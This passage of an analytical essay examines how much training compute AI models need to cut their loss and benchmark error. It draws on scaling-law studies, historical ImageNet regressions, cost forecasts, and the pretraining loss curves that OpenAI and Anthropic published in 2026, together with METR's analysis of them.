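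Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) points out that a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic compute axis can look like healthy, steady progress, even though compute has to rise exponentially to sustain it. The essay is mainly about the compute used to run models, but the arithmetic is the same for training.

Compute grows exponentially only if people want the same percentage cut in excess loss each year. If they instead wanted to cut the loss by 0.05 each year, starting from an excess of 0.175, compute would have to grow 6.6-fold in the first year, 18-fold in the second and about 470-fold in the third, which is much faster than exponential growth. If they accepted smaller percentage cuts each year, growth could be slower than exponential.

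The inference also requires, among other conditions, that the method stay fixed, since a better method can reach the same loss with less compute. Porian and colleagues found that better-tuned settings lowered the loss considerably for small models but only slightly for larger ones, so badly tuned small models will make scaling look more effective than it is.

Another condition is a fixed distribution of data. Hoffmann and colleagues found roughly equal growth of parameters and data on a second web dataset and on computer code, but Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by DeepSeek in which higher-quality data favored fewer tokens per parameter. Hoffmann's formula also doesn't apply once developers run out of new text and start repeating old text, because all of the runs behind it made less than one pass over their data.

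Training compute can keep growing only if someone keeps wanting a lower loss and paying for it. Scaling experiments can't test whether anyone will, because the researchers set the budgets themselves.

### How well the formula holds up

Recent work supports the basic pattern but leaves it uncertain how much compute a given accuracy requires outside the range of the experiments. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) noticed that the parameter counts in Hoffmann's paper differed by as much as 15 percent from those implied by the network designs listed beside them. Refitting the formula with two alternative sets of counts made no meaningful difference.

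They then deliberately distorted the parameter counts. Multiplying every count by a constant left the exponents nearly unchanged. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of parameters changed them more, because it affects small models most, and in the extreme cases α ranged from 0.20 to 0.48. With Besiroglu's data exponent, halving the reducible loss would then take between 28 and about 220 times the compute. Kaplan made an error of this second kind by leaving out the embedding parameters.

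The simple sum of two error terms is also slightly wrong. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, examined grids of several hundred training runs and found that increasing parameters and data together lowers the loss more than the separate terms predict. Hoffmann's formula was accurate in the middle of the grid but off by several percent where a model was very large for its data or very small for it. They proposed

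L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

which is Hoffmann's formula when k = 1. The extra exponent typically cut prediction errors by a factor of 1.5 to 3. For three runs larger than any used in the fit, the average error fell from 5.2 to 0.7 percent, although in a similar test on another group's data it barely moved, from 2.5 to 2.3 percent.

An error of 5 percent is larger than the 4.4 percent drop in total loss that 49 times GPT-3's compute would produce. The new formula preserves the main conclusion that the lowest excess loss for a given compute budget follows a power law. The exponent k applies to the whole sum, so this loss is proportional to C^(−kγ).

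Extrapolation is the larger problem. The usual fitting procedure starts a numerical search from many points and keeps the best result. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) looked for other formulas that fit at least as well. They used four published sets of training runs, including the one Besiroglu and colleagues had reconstructed, and extended the fits to 300 times the largest compute in each set. The formulas' estimates of the compute needed to reach a target loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. At fivefold annual growth, that difference equals 1.6 to 3.1 years, about as long as a whole halving takes.

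Some of that spread comes from poor searching, since the standard fits were 2 to 180 percent worse than the best possible one. But better searching doesn't remove it. On an artificial dataset, two formulas within 1 percent of the optimum still differed 75-fold.

A scaling law's accuracy also depends on the training runs used to fit it. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports that laws fitted to models with the same ratio of tokens to parameters predicted losses at other ratios poorly. In its tests, Hoffmann's formula explained 78 percent of the variation on average, and Kaplan's explained 50 percent.

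### From lower loss to better answers

Most people want a lower loss only as a means to more correct answers, and a small change in loss can accompany a large change in accuracy. Chinchilla's perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles was 7.16, compared with 7.75 for Gopher, a difference of about 4 percent in the loss. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6 percent of the questions correctly and Gopher 60.0 percent, so Chinchilla's share of wrong answers was almost a fifth lower.

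A small change in the average loss can hide a large change in the loss on the few tokens that determine whether an answer is right, because most of the tokens averaged have little to do with it. Small improvements also compound over long tasks. If a task has 100 independent steps and every one must be right, raising the success rate per step from 99 to 99.5 percent increases the chance of finishing correctly from 37 to 61 percent, while the average loss per step falls by only 0.005.

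The benefit is uneven, however. Chinchilla scored the same as Gopher on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, and did worse in four of the MMLU subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic. Hoffmann and colleagues also cautioned that Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text, which may have included more of the test material, so they put more weight on the exam results than on perplexity.

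A lower loss doesn't guarantee better answers. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues proved this in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) for the simple task of copying a string of zeros and ones. If a model can copy the start of some infinite string with complete confidence, no matter how long that start is, then there are other strings that it copies wrongly, and its loss on them approaches zero as they get longer.

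The proof relies on the fact that, in many Transformers, changing a single symbol in a long enough input barely changes the output. A model that confidently copies a long row of zeros will therefore also produce all zeros when the last symbol is a one. It gets that symbol wrong, but the penalty almost disappears when averaged over the whole string. Veličković and colleagues saw the same pattern in a small Transformer trained to copy and in Gemma 3 4B, an openly available language model from Google.

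The theorem assumes that the model always outputs its most likely symbol and that it handles word positions in one of the ways common today. It shows that such failures exist but not how often they occur in ordinary use, so it is compatible with Chinchilla's broad gains. Veličković and colleagues also cite practical evidence from studies in which models had low perplexity on a long text but failed to retrieve facts from the middle of it.

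A separate problem is that a model's confidence can make loss a misleading guide to accuracy, including on short answers. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions. One is right 70 percent of the time and always gives its answer a probability of 0.7, for a loss of 0.61. The other is right 85 percent of the time but always gives its answer a probability of 0.99, and its loss is 0.70 because confident mistakes add heavily to the loss. Anyone choosing by loss would pick the less accurate model. Veličković and colleagues followed a model through training on a small logic task and found that such wrong choices arose mainly when the test data differed from the training data.

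## What past benchmark gains cost in compute

Several studies have estimated how much compute is needed to improve accuracy, using published benchmark results instead of controlled experiments. Some also forecast that the amount needed would soon become prohibitive.

### The price of halving an error rate

A well-known estimate is that halving an image classifier's error takes more than 500 times as much compute. It comes from a regression by Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020). They searched an archive of preprints for work on particular benchmarks, found 1,058 papers, and read them by hand for error rates and computing details. Few papers gave enough computing detail. On ImageNet, where models sort photographs into 1,000 categories, they found 166 models but operation counts for only 62.

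They then fitted the line

log(1/error) = a + b × log(compute)

which means that compute grows as (1/error)^(1/b). The slope b for ImageNet was 0.11, so compute grew as roughly the ninth power of the improvement, and 2⁹ is 512. The phrase "more than 500 times" comes from a magazine article by the same team, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns*. The 95 percent interval for the exponent was 7 to 13.9, so halving the error might take anywhere from 128 to about 15,000 times as much.

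However, this regression was based on the operations in a single pass through the network, roughly the work of classifying one photograph, rather than on training compute. The paper's other measure, estimated from the hardware and the training time, is closer to training compute. It gave an exponent of about 14, which means that halving the error takes about 16,000 times the compute.

A revised *Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, posted in July 2022, covered 1,527 papers and counted operations over the whole of training. The ImageNet slope, now estimated from 80 models, was 0.082. The paper rounds this to 0.08, which gives an exponent of 12.5 and means that each halving of the error rate takes over 5,000 times as much compute. Without the rounding, it takes about 4,700 times as much. Both figures are roughly ten times the one that became well known.

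| Task | Exponent, 2020 | Exponent, 2022 | Compute to halve the error, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, by operations | 9 | 12.2 | 4,700 times |
| Image classification, by hardware | 14 | 10.8 | 1,800 times |
| Question answering | 7.7 | 10.5 | 1,400 times |
| Object detection | About 50 | 16 | 66,000 times |
| Finding names in text | About 50 | 37 | About 10¹¹ times |

The estimates outside image classification are fragile. The last row relies on 12 models, and its interval runs from 20 to 200. For object detection, an exponent of 50 means that halving the error takes 10¹⁵ times the compute, but adding two years of data lowers that estimate to 66,000 times.

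Thompson and colleagues compared these exponents with a theoretical minimum of 4. Statistical error typically falls no faster than one over the square root of the number of examples, so reducing it by a factor of k takes at least k² times the data. If the network must also have more parameters than examples, parameters grow by k² as well, and compute, which scales with the product of parameters and examples, grows by k⁴. Halving the error would then take at least 16 times the compute. But the assumption about parameters doesn't always hold, so 4 is better treated as a rough reference point than as a strict minimum. GPT-3 had less than one parameter per training token, and in Baidu's controlled experiments the best image models grew more slowly than their datasets.

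### What the regressions mix together

Baidu's experiments implied that halving an image classifier's error takes about 34 times the compute, far less than the historical estimates of 500 or 4,700 times. Both kinds of estimate can be right for their own data, because the historical estimates combine several factors.

When Thompson and colleagues added the year of publication to the revised regression to account for better methods, the exponent rose from 12.2 to 15.5. At a fixed date, halving the error would then take about 46,000 times the compute, and three years of better methods would reduce error as much as a tenfold increase in compute. Compute and methods advanced together, so the regression has little basis for separating their effects. Individual networks can also be far from the average. *StableTTA* (2026) reports that AlexNet needs 0.71 billion operations per image and gets 43.5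 percent of images wrong, while EfficientNet-B2 needs 1.09 billion and gets 19.4 percent wrong. EfficientNet-B2 therefore has less than half the error with about 1.5 times the operations, on the same per-image measure that produced the factor of 512.

The estimates also depend on which variable the regression predicts. Thompson and colleagues predicted error from compute. Predicting compute from error with the same data multiplies the exponent by the share of variance explained, which was 43 percent in 2020 and 71 percent in 2022. This lowers the exponents to 3.9 and 8.7, so halving the error takes about 15 and 400 times as much compute, respectively. Predicting error from compute is better if the compute figures are accurate and the scatter comes from differences between methods, while the reverse is better if the scatter comes from inaccurate compute figures. Both sources of scatter are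 present, so the data can't establish a single figure for the compute needed.

None of this brings the later estimate down to 34, and the main reason is probably the amount of training data. Baidu's researchers enlarged the training set along with the model. Most ImageNet researchers trained on the same 1.3 million labeled images, so they could use extra compute only for larger networks or more passes over the data, which reduce estimation error much less than new images do. The EfficientNet family, whose designers varied network size on that fixed dataset, has an exponent of 12.3 when compute is measured in operations per image, almost the same as the field's.

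Thompson and colleagues offer a different explanation, that a family of networks can seem to scale well merely because its small members perform badly. The NASNet family has an exponent of only 5.3, and extrapolating its trend to the compute of one of the largest vision models predicts an error of 6.85 percent, more than two percentage points below the record at the time. Nobody had built such a NASNet, which suggests that the trend doesn't continue. This is a good reason to be cautious about extrapolating from small models. The 2020 version of *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* had no such comparison, and a commenter on the Alignment Forum harshly criticized it for ignoring earlier scaling research.

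Models tested on ImageNet are not all trained on the same data. *ViT-5* (2026) reports 86.0 percent accuracy for a network trained on ImageNet alone. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports 89.3 percent for a network that was trained on much larger outside collections, with only a final layer fitted to ImageNet. If a regression of accuracy on compute includes both kinds of model, it attributes some of the benefit of the extra images to compute.

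The benchmark's labels also limit the accuracy it can measure. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabeled its 50,000 test images and found about 12 percent of the original labels wrong. A third of the images show objects from several categories, and 3.8 percent show objects from none of them. A perfect classifier would therefore have an apparent error of at least 12 percent on the old labels, and models with lower error must be reproducing some of the mistakes. As measured error approaches such a limit, each further reduction takes more compute, and the fitted exponent rises.

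Selective publication probably has the opposite effect. Researchers have little reason to publish a model that used more compute but failed to beat one that used less, so the published results make compute look more effective than it was.

### Working backward from accuracy targets

In *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos (2019) collected accuracy targets for five tasks from experts and earlier studies, then used the learning curves from Baidu's experiments to calculate the data and model size each target required. From these they estimated how long one pass over the data would take on a single chip similar to Nvidia's V100.

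| Task | Error, then and target | Data | Parameters | One pass on one chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting words | 3.37 to 2.48 nats per word | 100 times | 23 times | 85 years |
| Predicting characters | 1.30 to 0.70 bits per character | 971 times | 456 times | 9,600 years |
| Translation | 28 to 12 percent | 750 times | 90 times | 44 years |
| Speech recognition | 9.5 to 4 percent | 33 times | 6.6 times | 93 days |
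| Image classification | 19.4 to 5 percent | 81 times | 12 times | 84 days |

(A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural, and a bit is the unit when its base is 2.)

The language targets looked the most remote, but developers soon trained models of the required size. The projected word model had 23.8 billion parameters, trained on 77 billion words and needed 85 years on one chip, or about 3.4 × 10²² FLOP at the throughput the paper assumes. A year later, GPT-3 had over seven times as many parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens and used about nine times as much compute. The character model was projected to need about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and GPT-4 passed that in 2023 with an estimated 2 × 10²⁵.

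Chinchilla seems to have reached the target accuracy. Its per-word perplexity of 7.16 on Wikipedia articles corresponds to 1.97 nats, well below the target of 2.48, though the comparison is loose because the texts are different.

The decades of computing required on one chip turned out to be a small obstacle because developers could use thousands of chips at once. In the paper's own example, a more efficient design cut the word model's time per pass to about seven years under ideal conditions, and spreading the work over 2,048 chips cut it to about a week.

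The projection for images was much too optimistic. The target of 5 percent error was supposed to take about 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per pass over the data. In their revised estimate, Thompson and colleagues put the record model of 2022 at about 10²³ FLOP, enough for a thousand such passes, but its error was still 9 percent. The learning curve behind the projection has no irreducible error term, so it ignores the limit that wrong labels place on measured accuracy.

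### Chess, weather and oil

Neural networks may not be the only programs that need far more compute to become more accurate. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) examines five fields, most of which had relied on other methods for decades. It mainly measures the power of the machines that play the games or make the predictions, not the compute used to train a model. In each field, performance rose by a roughly constant amount with every tenfold increase in computing power.

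| Field | Gain from ten times the computing power | Variance explained | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% | 104 |
| Temperature three days ahead | Error smaller by 0.33°F | 94% | 22 |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 5 |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% | 33 |

Chess and weather forecasting illustrate why gains require so much computation. A chess program that considers 10 moves at each turn must evaluate 10,000 positions to look four turns ahead and a million to look six. A weather model divides the atmosphere into cells, and halving their size in all three dimensions takes eight times as much computation. Neither calculation involves learning from data. The weather example closely resembles the cell argument in approximation theory.

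Chess, weather and oil are good evidence that neural networks aren't unusual in needing multiplicative increases in compute for steady gains. Go and protein folding are weaker evidence because the strongest Go programs in the sample, the AlphaGo family, are neural networks, and so are the AlphaFold systems among the five protein-folding results.

The comparison also depends on the units. Elo ratings are logarithmic, so a lead of 400 points means expected odds of 10 to 1. A gain of 242 points therefore multiplies the odds by about four, and doubling them takes only about three times the computing power. Chess performance grows linearly with exponential growth in compute if it is measured in rating points, but follows an ordinary power law if it is measured in odds. For weather, the linear trend can't continue indefinitely. The three-day error was 3.0 degrees in 2017, and if it fell by a third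 of a degree with each tenfold increase in computing power, it would reach zero after nine such increases.

Because hardware and algorithms improved together, a regression of chess ratings on hardware alone counts some of the effect of better algorithms as an effect of hardware. Thompson, Ge and Manso therefore understate the role of algorithms when they attribute only the unexplained 12 percent of the variation in ratings to other causes, such as better algorithms. According to a study they cite, a modern chess program running on an ordinary 1994 computer would have matched the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov, was a supercomputer that evaluated 200 million positions a second.

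The oil estimate is the weakest. The researchers meant to study four companies but had usable data only for BP. BP's computing power grew about 200,000-fold from 1999 to 2020, which at 43 points per tenfold increase would have raised its success rate by about 230 percentage points. The estimate makes sense only because the researchers also subtracted 14 points a year to account for the easy sites running out. A small error in that trend would change the result considerably.

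The case for causation rests on experiments in each field. For example, before buying a faster computer, the US weather agency NOAA tests whether longer calculations give better forecasts, and it uses the results in its case for funding. This is direct evidence that demand for accuracy can lead an organization to buy more compute. Chess shows that this demand has limits. The cost of the computing used in chess has fallen since Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, although more computing would still have improved the programs.

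### How the cost forecasts turned out

The 2020 paper projected that reaching a 5 percent error on ImageNet would take 10²⁸ FLOP and cost $100 billion. The 2021 article added that recent gains, if they continued, would bring the error down to that level by 2025. The projection multiplied the compute behind the 2020 record of 11.5 percent by 100,000, which matches the hardware exponent of 14, not the ninth power quoted beside it. At the ninth power, the same improvement would take about 1,800 times the compute, or roughly $2 billion at the paper's prices.

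Two years later, the projection for the same target had fallen to 10²⁶ FLOP and $1 billion. The record error had dropped to 9 percent, but the fitted compute for the record model was still 10²³ FLOP to the nearest power of ten. With an exponent of 14, that improvement should have taken about 30 times as much compute.

Computing has also become cheaper. MIT's *Shrinking Deep Learning's Carbon Footprint* put the cost of training GPT-3 at $4.6 million or more in 2020. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision. At 40 percent utilization and an assumed rent of $2.50 an hour, training GPT-3 on H100s would cost about $550,000, and 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $170 million. The revised compute estimate accounts for a factor of 100 in the total drop from $100 billion to $170 million, and cheaper computing accounts for a factor of about 6.

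Even so, ordinary ImageNet error rates in 2026 are well above 5 percent. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 625 of the categories. The best, EVA-02, had an error of 9.9 percent on the original labels. *StableTTA* reports errors of about 4 percent, but its method also raises AlexNet's accuracy from 56.5 to 89.3 percent without retraining. A jump that large suggests the test isn't comparable with classifying each photograph separately.

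Much of the remaining error comes from the labels. On images where the old and new annotators agreed on a single label, EVA-02 was wrong only 3.6 percent of the time. Where the new annotators replaced the old label with a different one, it gave the corrected label for 27 percent of images, compared with 38 percent for OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4o. EVA-02 had trained on ImageNet and had apparently learned some of its labeling patterns. The 5 percent target may therefore have been a poor measure of recognition.

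Thompson and colleagues did not expect anyone to pay the costs they projected. They predicted that researchers would find cheaper methods or give up on the targets, and that progress would otherwise stall. They were wrong that deep learning would soon run into prohibitive costs, because they assumed that progress meant lower error on 2020 benchmarks and that developers wouldn't pay for far larger training runs. By July 2025, xAI had trained Grok 4 with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, five times the amount that the revised paper had priced at $1 billion.

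Developers spent that compute on general-purpose models instead of on raising the ImageNet accuracy that these regressions measured. In the comparison by Kisel and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 76.4 percent on the original ImageNet labels, below every specialized image model, and 82.4 percent on the corrected labels.

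## What the laboratories' own loss figures show

Anyone can run a benchmark on a commercial model, but measuring its pretraining loss requires the raw model from before later training. The leading American companies seldom release those raw models or publish their own measurements. However, OpenAI released a loss series on November 22, 2026, and Anthropic responded with its own curve on December 4. Together they show how prediction accuracy changed while training compute was growing.

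### OpenAI's thirteen models

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, says he thinks most of what AI models can do comes from the simple process of training a predictor on a very large body of data. He describes the other techniques as mostly ways of using the result. On this view, the loss is the natural measure of progress. Pachocki admits that publishing loss figures gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands.

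OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on the same held-out code from its own codebase. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and that later models went below 0.8. A model with a loss of about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

These seemingly small differences are averages over every token. The typical probability (geometric mean) that the model gives the correct next token is 37 percent at a loss of 0.99, 40 percent at 0.91 and 47 percent at 0.76. Perplexity, the equivalent number of equally likely options, falls from 2.7 to 2.1 over this range.

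Because OpenAI scored old and new models on the same code, changes in the test material can't explain the decline. The code was also internal, so models are less likely to have memorized it from the web. But the series doesn't measure how well the models predict ordinary prose, and it omits their training compute, size and amount of training data. It also plots each model by the date of its release or evaluation, which may be long after pretraining ended.

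### A break in February 2026

METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, analyzed the series two days later. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits the series with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and by about 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. The fit leaves out an unreleased internal model.

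Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. Going from a loss of 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the slower rate and less than five months at the faster rate.

The ratio of seven is less certain than the acceleration. The steep line covers at most nine months of releases. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's range as roughly four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

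The loss also fell unevenly in the earlier period, so the slope of 0.022 a year averages one large early drop with a long plateau. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a commentary on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that GPT-5.2 differed little from GPT-4, although it came out almost three years later. Sustained improvement resumed with GPT-5.3.

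That plateau is hard to reconcile with a steady increase in pretraining compute. Under Besiroglu's version of the scaling law, fivefold annual growth in compute cuts the excess loss by about 25 percent a year. GPT-4's excess loss on this code must have been at least 0.15, because a later model reached a loss of 0.76. Two years of such growth with an unchanged method should therefore have lowered the loss by at least 0.065. OpenAI's o3, released two years after GPT-4, improved on it by only about 0.008, to 0.902. The law was fitted to web text, so its exponent may be wrong for code, but an eightfold shortfall is large. Either OpenAI was not putting that much more compute into pretraining the models it released, or the series does not capture some of their improvement.

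### A delayed scale-up

The first possibility has some support. The LessWrong commenter gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as the combined result of two years of research. By then OpenAI also had far more computing power than its earlier pretraining runs had used. According to gw, the company applied the accumulated research and then quickly trained a few models, each larger than the last.

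The timing is plausible. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, and outside estimates of the length of OpenAI's largest runs are three or four months. gw doesn't claim to have proved this explanation, but calls it the null hypothesis against which others should be tested, and criticizes METR's report for leaving it out.

If gw is right, the long-run average is a better guide than either of METR's slopes. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and OpenAI had reached a loss of 0.76 by November 2026 at the latest, so the loss fell by about 0.04 a year over the whole period. That is twice the rate before the break and about a quarter of the rate after it. The catch-up would also end once OpenAI had used up its backlog of ideas and spare computing power.

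Pachocki is more optimistic. According to the post, a similar "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining could arrive as soon as 2027, which implies that better methods drove much of the fall in 2026. gw's account includes better methods too, so the two differ mainly over whether the fast rate will last. Neither specifies how much of the drop came from research and how much from larger runs, and without that split no one can work out what the extra compute achieved.

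### Possible measurement problems

OpenAI switched to a new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The new tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and so tends to produce longer tokens, which are harder to predict. Don't Worry About the Vase raises the concern that the published series may not correct for this.

If GPT-4o's tokens were 5 percent longer than GPT-4's on this code, its uncorrected loss of 0.904 would be equivalent to 0.861 on GPT-4's scale. Loss would then have fallen by about 0.05 between the two models, although it appears to have stalled. The tokenizer switch happened in 2024, so it can't have caused the steep fall of 2026. But it could make the decline before 2026 look slower than it was, which would inflate METR's ratio.

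OpenAI acknowledges that the held-out set is small. An unusually hard file raises every model's loss, so it affects the differences between models less than the losses themselves. Random noise is therefore unlikely to explain a decline that continued across several releases. The greater risk is that a small sample of one company's code is unrepresentative, and that models improved faster or slower on it than on code in general.

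The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact. Don't Worry About the Vase calls this possible but doubtful. Ord also points out that recent models train with more emphasis on code, so their loss could fall faster on code than on other text.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides some evidence on that last point. Ivanov measured the losses of the base models behind 19 openly available reasoning models, which are models trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer. The tests used three collections of text (web pages, code and miscellaneous material), all written after the models' training data ended. Losses on the three collections correlated strongly, and using code instead of web text hardly changed the results.

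So code is probably a reasonable test material for comparing models in general. But OpenAI may still have changed its own mix of training data in 2026, which would affect its series even if other developers' models showed no such problem. OpenAI could settle this quickly, without retraining anything, by measuring losses on a few other kinds of text.

### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic's loss also fell over time. In an update to its analysis, METR judged that the decline had probably sped up in 2026, though less clearly than at OpenAI. Techkoll reports that one reason for the difference may be that Anthropic's loss kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. An industry-wide breakthrough in early 2026 should have affected both companies, so the weaker acceleration at Anthropic is mild evidence that something specific to OpenAI, such as the delay gw describes, explains part of the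 change there.

Losses are not a sound basis for ranking the two companies, because each measured its models on its own internal code, and a repetitive codebase is easier to predict than a varied one. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, explains that only the slopes are comparable.

Differences in token length distort even comparisons of slopes between companies. If one company's tokens are 10 percent longer than another's, the same improvement produces a 10 percent larger drop in its loss per token. It is safest to compare a company's rate of improvement before 2026 with its own rate afterward, because token length cancels out if it stays constant.

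Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits on loss and other measures, and that each commit not to cross a limit until it can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Kaplan replied that loss alone is a poor basis for a limit, partly because developers could respond by relying more on reinforcement learning.

### GPT-4o and o3

These curves do not capture how reinforcement learning changes a model's capabilities, and OpenAI's own models show that the change can be large. The table combines losses and index scores from oaoage with release dates from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

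| Model | Released | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |

The index is Anthropic's version of the ECI. Epoch AI's earlier scores differ slightly, at 128 to 130 for versions of GPT-4o and 147 for o3, but the gap is nearly as large.

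The losses of GPT-4o and o3 differ by only 0.002, which suggests that they had the same base model or closely related ones, but their index scores differ by 22 points. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Better prediction also helps. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher. But o3 then scored 12 points above GPT-4.5 despite having a higher loss. If OpenAI's main goal had been the lowest possible loss, it probably would not have followed GPT-4.5 with a model that was worse at prediction. It kept releasing such models for most of a year, and in December 2025 GPT-5.2's loss was still close to GPT-4's.

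However, o3 is more accurate than GPT-4o in the everyday sense that it answers more of the index's benchmark questions correctly. The comparison is strong evidence against the idea that developers care only about predicting text, but it is compatible with the broader idea that they want more correct answers and have found more than one way to get them.

Ivanov estimated how much of the progress happens outside pretraining, using the 19 open models, which came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and had between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. Ivanov fitted a regression that predicts a model's ECI score from its release date and its base model's loss, adjusted for differences between tokenizers. At a fixed loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year (95 percent interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52 percent of that pace (interval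 35 to 75 percent) would have continued even with no improvement in the loss.

The regression can't identify what produced the 6.9 points, because the release date stands in for everything that changed over those 18 months. Better reinforcement learning is the obvious candidate, but a base model can also improve in ways that don't show up in its average loss. Ivanov is unsure whether the result holds for the leading closed models.

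Loss still matters for what a model can eventually do. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and chess experiments by Shen and colleagues suggest that a model that predicts better also does better after reinforcement learning.

### Why the capability indices show no break

METR found no break in the ECI or in its own METR Capability Index (MCI) corresponding to the steep fall in loss in 2026. If lower loss makes models more capable, that fall should have shown up in capability scores.

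A rough calculation shows how surprising this is. Going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 lowered the loss by 0.08 and raised Epoch AI's score by about 7 points. At that ratio, the faster decline in loss since February 2026 should have added about 12 points a year to OpenAI's pace. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, the score rose four times as much per unit of loss, which implies an extra 48 points a year. Epoch AI found a trend of 16.6 points a year for the frontier as a whole, so even an extra 12 would be conspicuous.

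Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, offered a possible explanation on December 5. As Techkoll describes their note, models differ both in how well they predict the next token and in how effectively they use many output tokens. A model that uses a long written chain of reasoning well can solve problems it couldn't solve in one step. Both indices let models write at length, but the loss doesn't measure this skill. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI says that chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity.

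The balance between prediction and reasoning at length has changed over time in OpenAI's models. In 2024 and 2025, the company's scores could rise even though the loss was nearly flat, because its models learned to reason at length. In 2026, better prediction may have become the main source of improvement. If so, the loss would show a sharp break while the indices continued at much the same pace.

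Past index scores fit the first half of this account. Epoch AI found that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90 percent in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. OpenAI's loss was then in the middle of a long plateau.

In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argues that only OpenAI's models sped up during that earlier acceleration, roughly doubling their rate of improvement. Anthropic's models had a similar doubling in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning caused both changes, and that Anthropic reached that scale later. If so, the largest known changes in the pace of capability gains came from a stage of training that the loss curves omit.

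The second half of METR's explanation is weaker. It requires the gains from longer reasoning to have slowed at about the time the gains from prediction sped up. Otherwise, the combined gains would have made the indices accelerate. Such timing is possible, but it would be a convenient coincidence. METR's researchers present the idea as a hypothesis, in a type of note that gets less review than METR's full reports.

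Researchers could test the hypothesis by scoring the same 13 models on questions they must answer without written reasoning. If METR is right, those scores should show a clear break in early 2026. If they don't, the steep fall in loss may have been mostly an improvement at predicting OpenAI's code.

### The missing compute figures

Both companies plotted their losses against time, which is the main obstacle to working out how much compute greater accuracy requires. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed OpenAI's chart but wished for the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Without that, a drop in loss could reflect more compute, better methods or a different mix of data. Anthropic gave an upper limit of 10²⁶ FLOP for most of its 2026 models, but that limit doesn't show how much compute was used at particular points on the curve.

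Outside estimates of compute are too rough to fill in the missing compute axis. Epoch AI lists GPT-4.5 at more than 10²⁶ FLOP, at least five times the estimate for GPT-4, and its loss was about 0.034 lower. These models are the best pair available for comparison, but GPT-4's compute estimate is speculative, its loss is rounded, and the two losses may have been measured with different tokenizers.

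The irreducible loss of OpenAI's code is also unknown, and any estimate of the compute needed to lower the loss depends heavily on it. If the irreducible loss were 0.50, the improvement from 0.91 to 0.76 would remove 37 percent of the excess, and Besiroglu's exponent implies that this would take 13 times as much compute with an unchanged method. If the irreducible loss were 0.70, the same improvement would remove 71 percent of the excess and take about 1,100 times as much compute. The published curves give no reason to prefer either figure.

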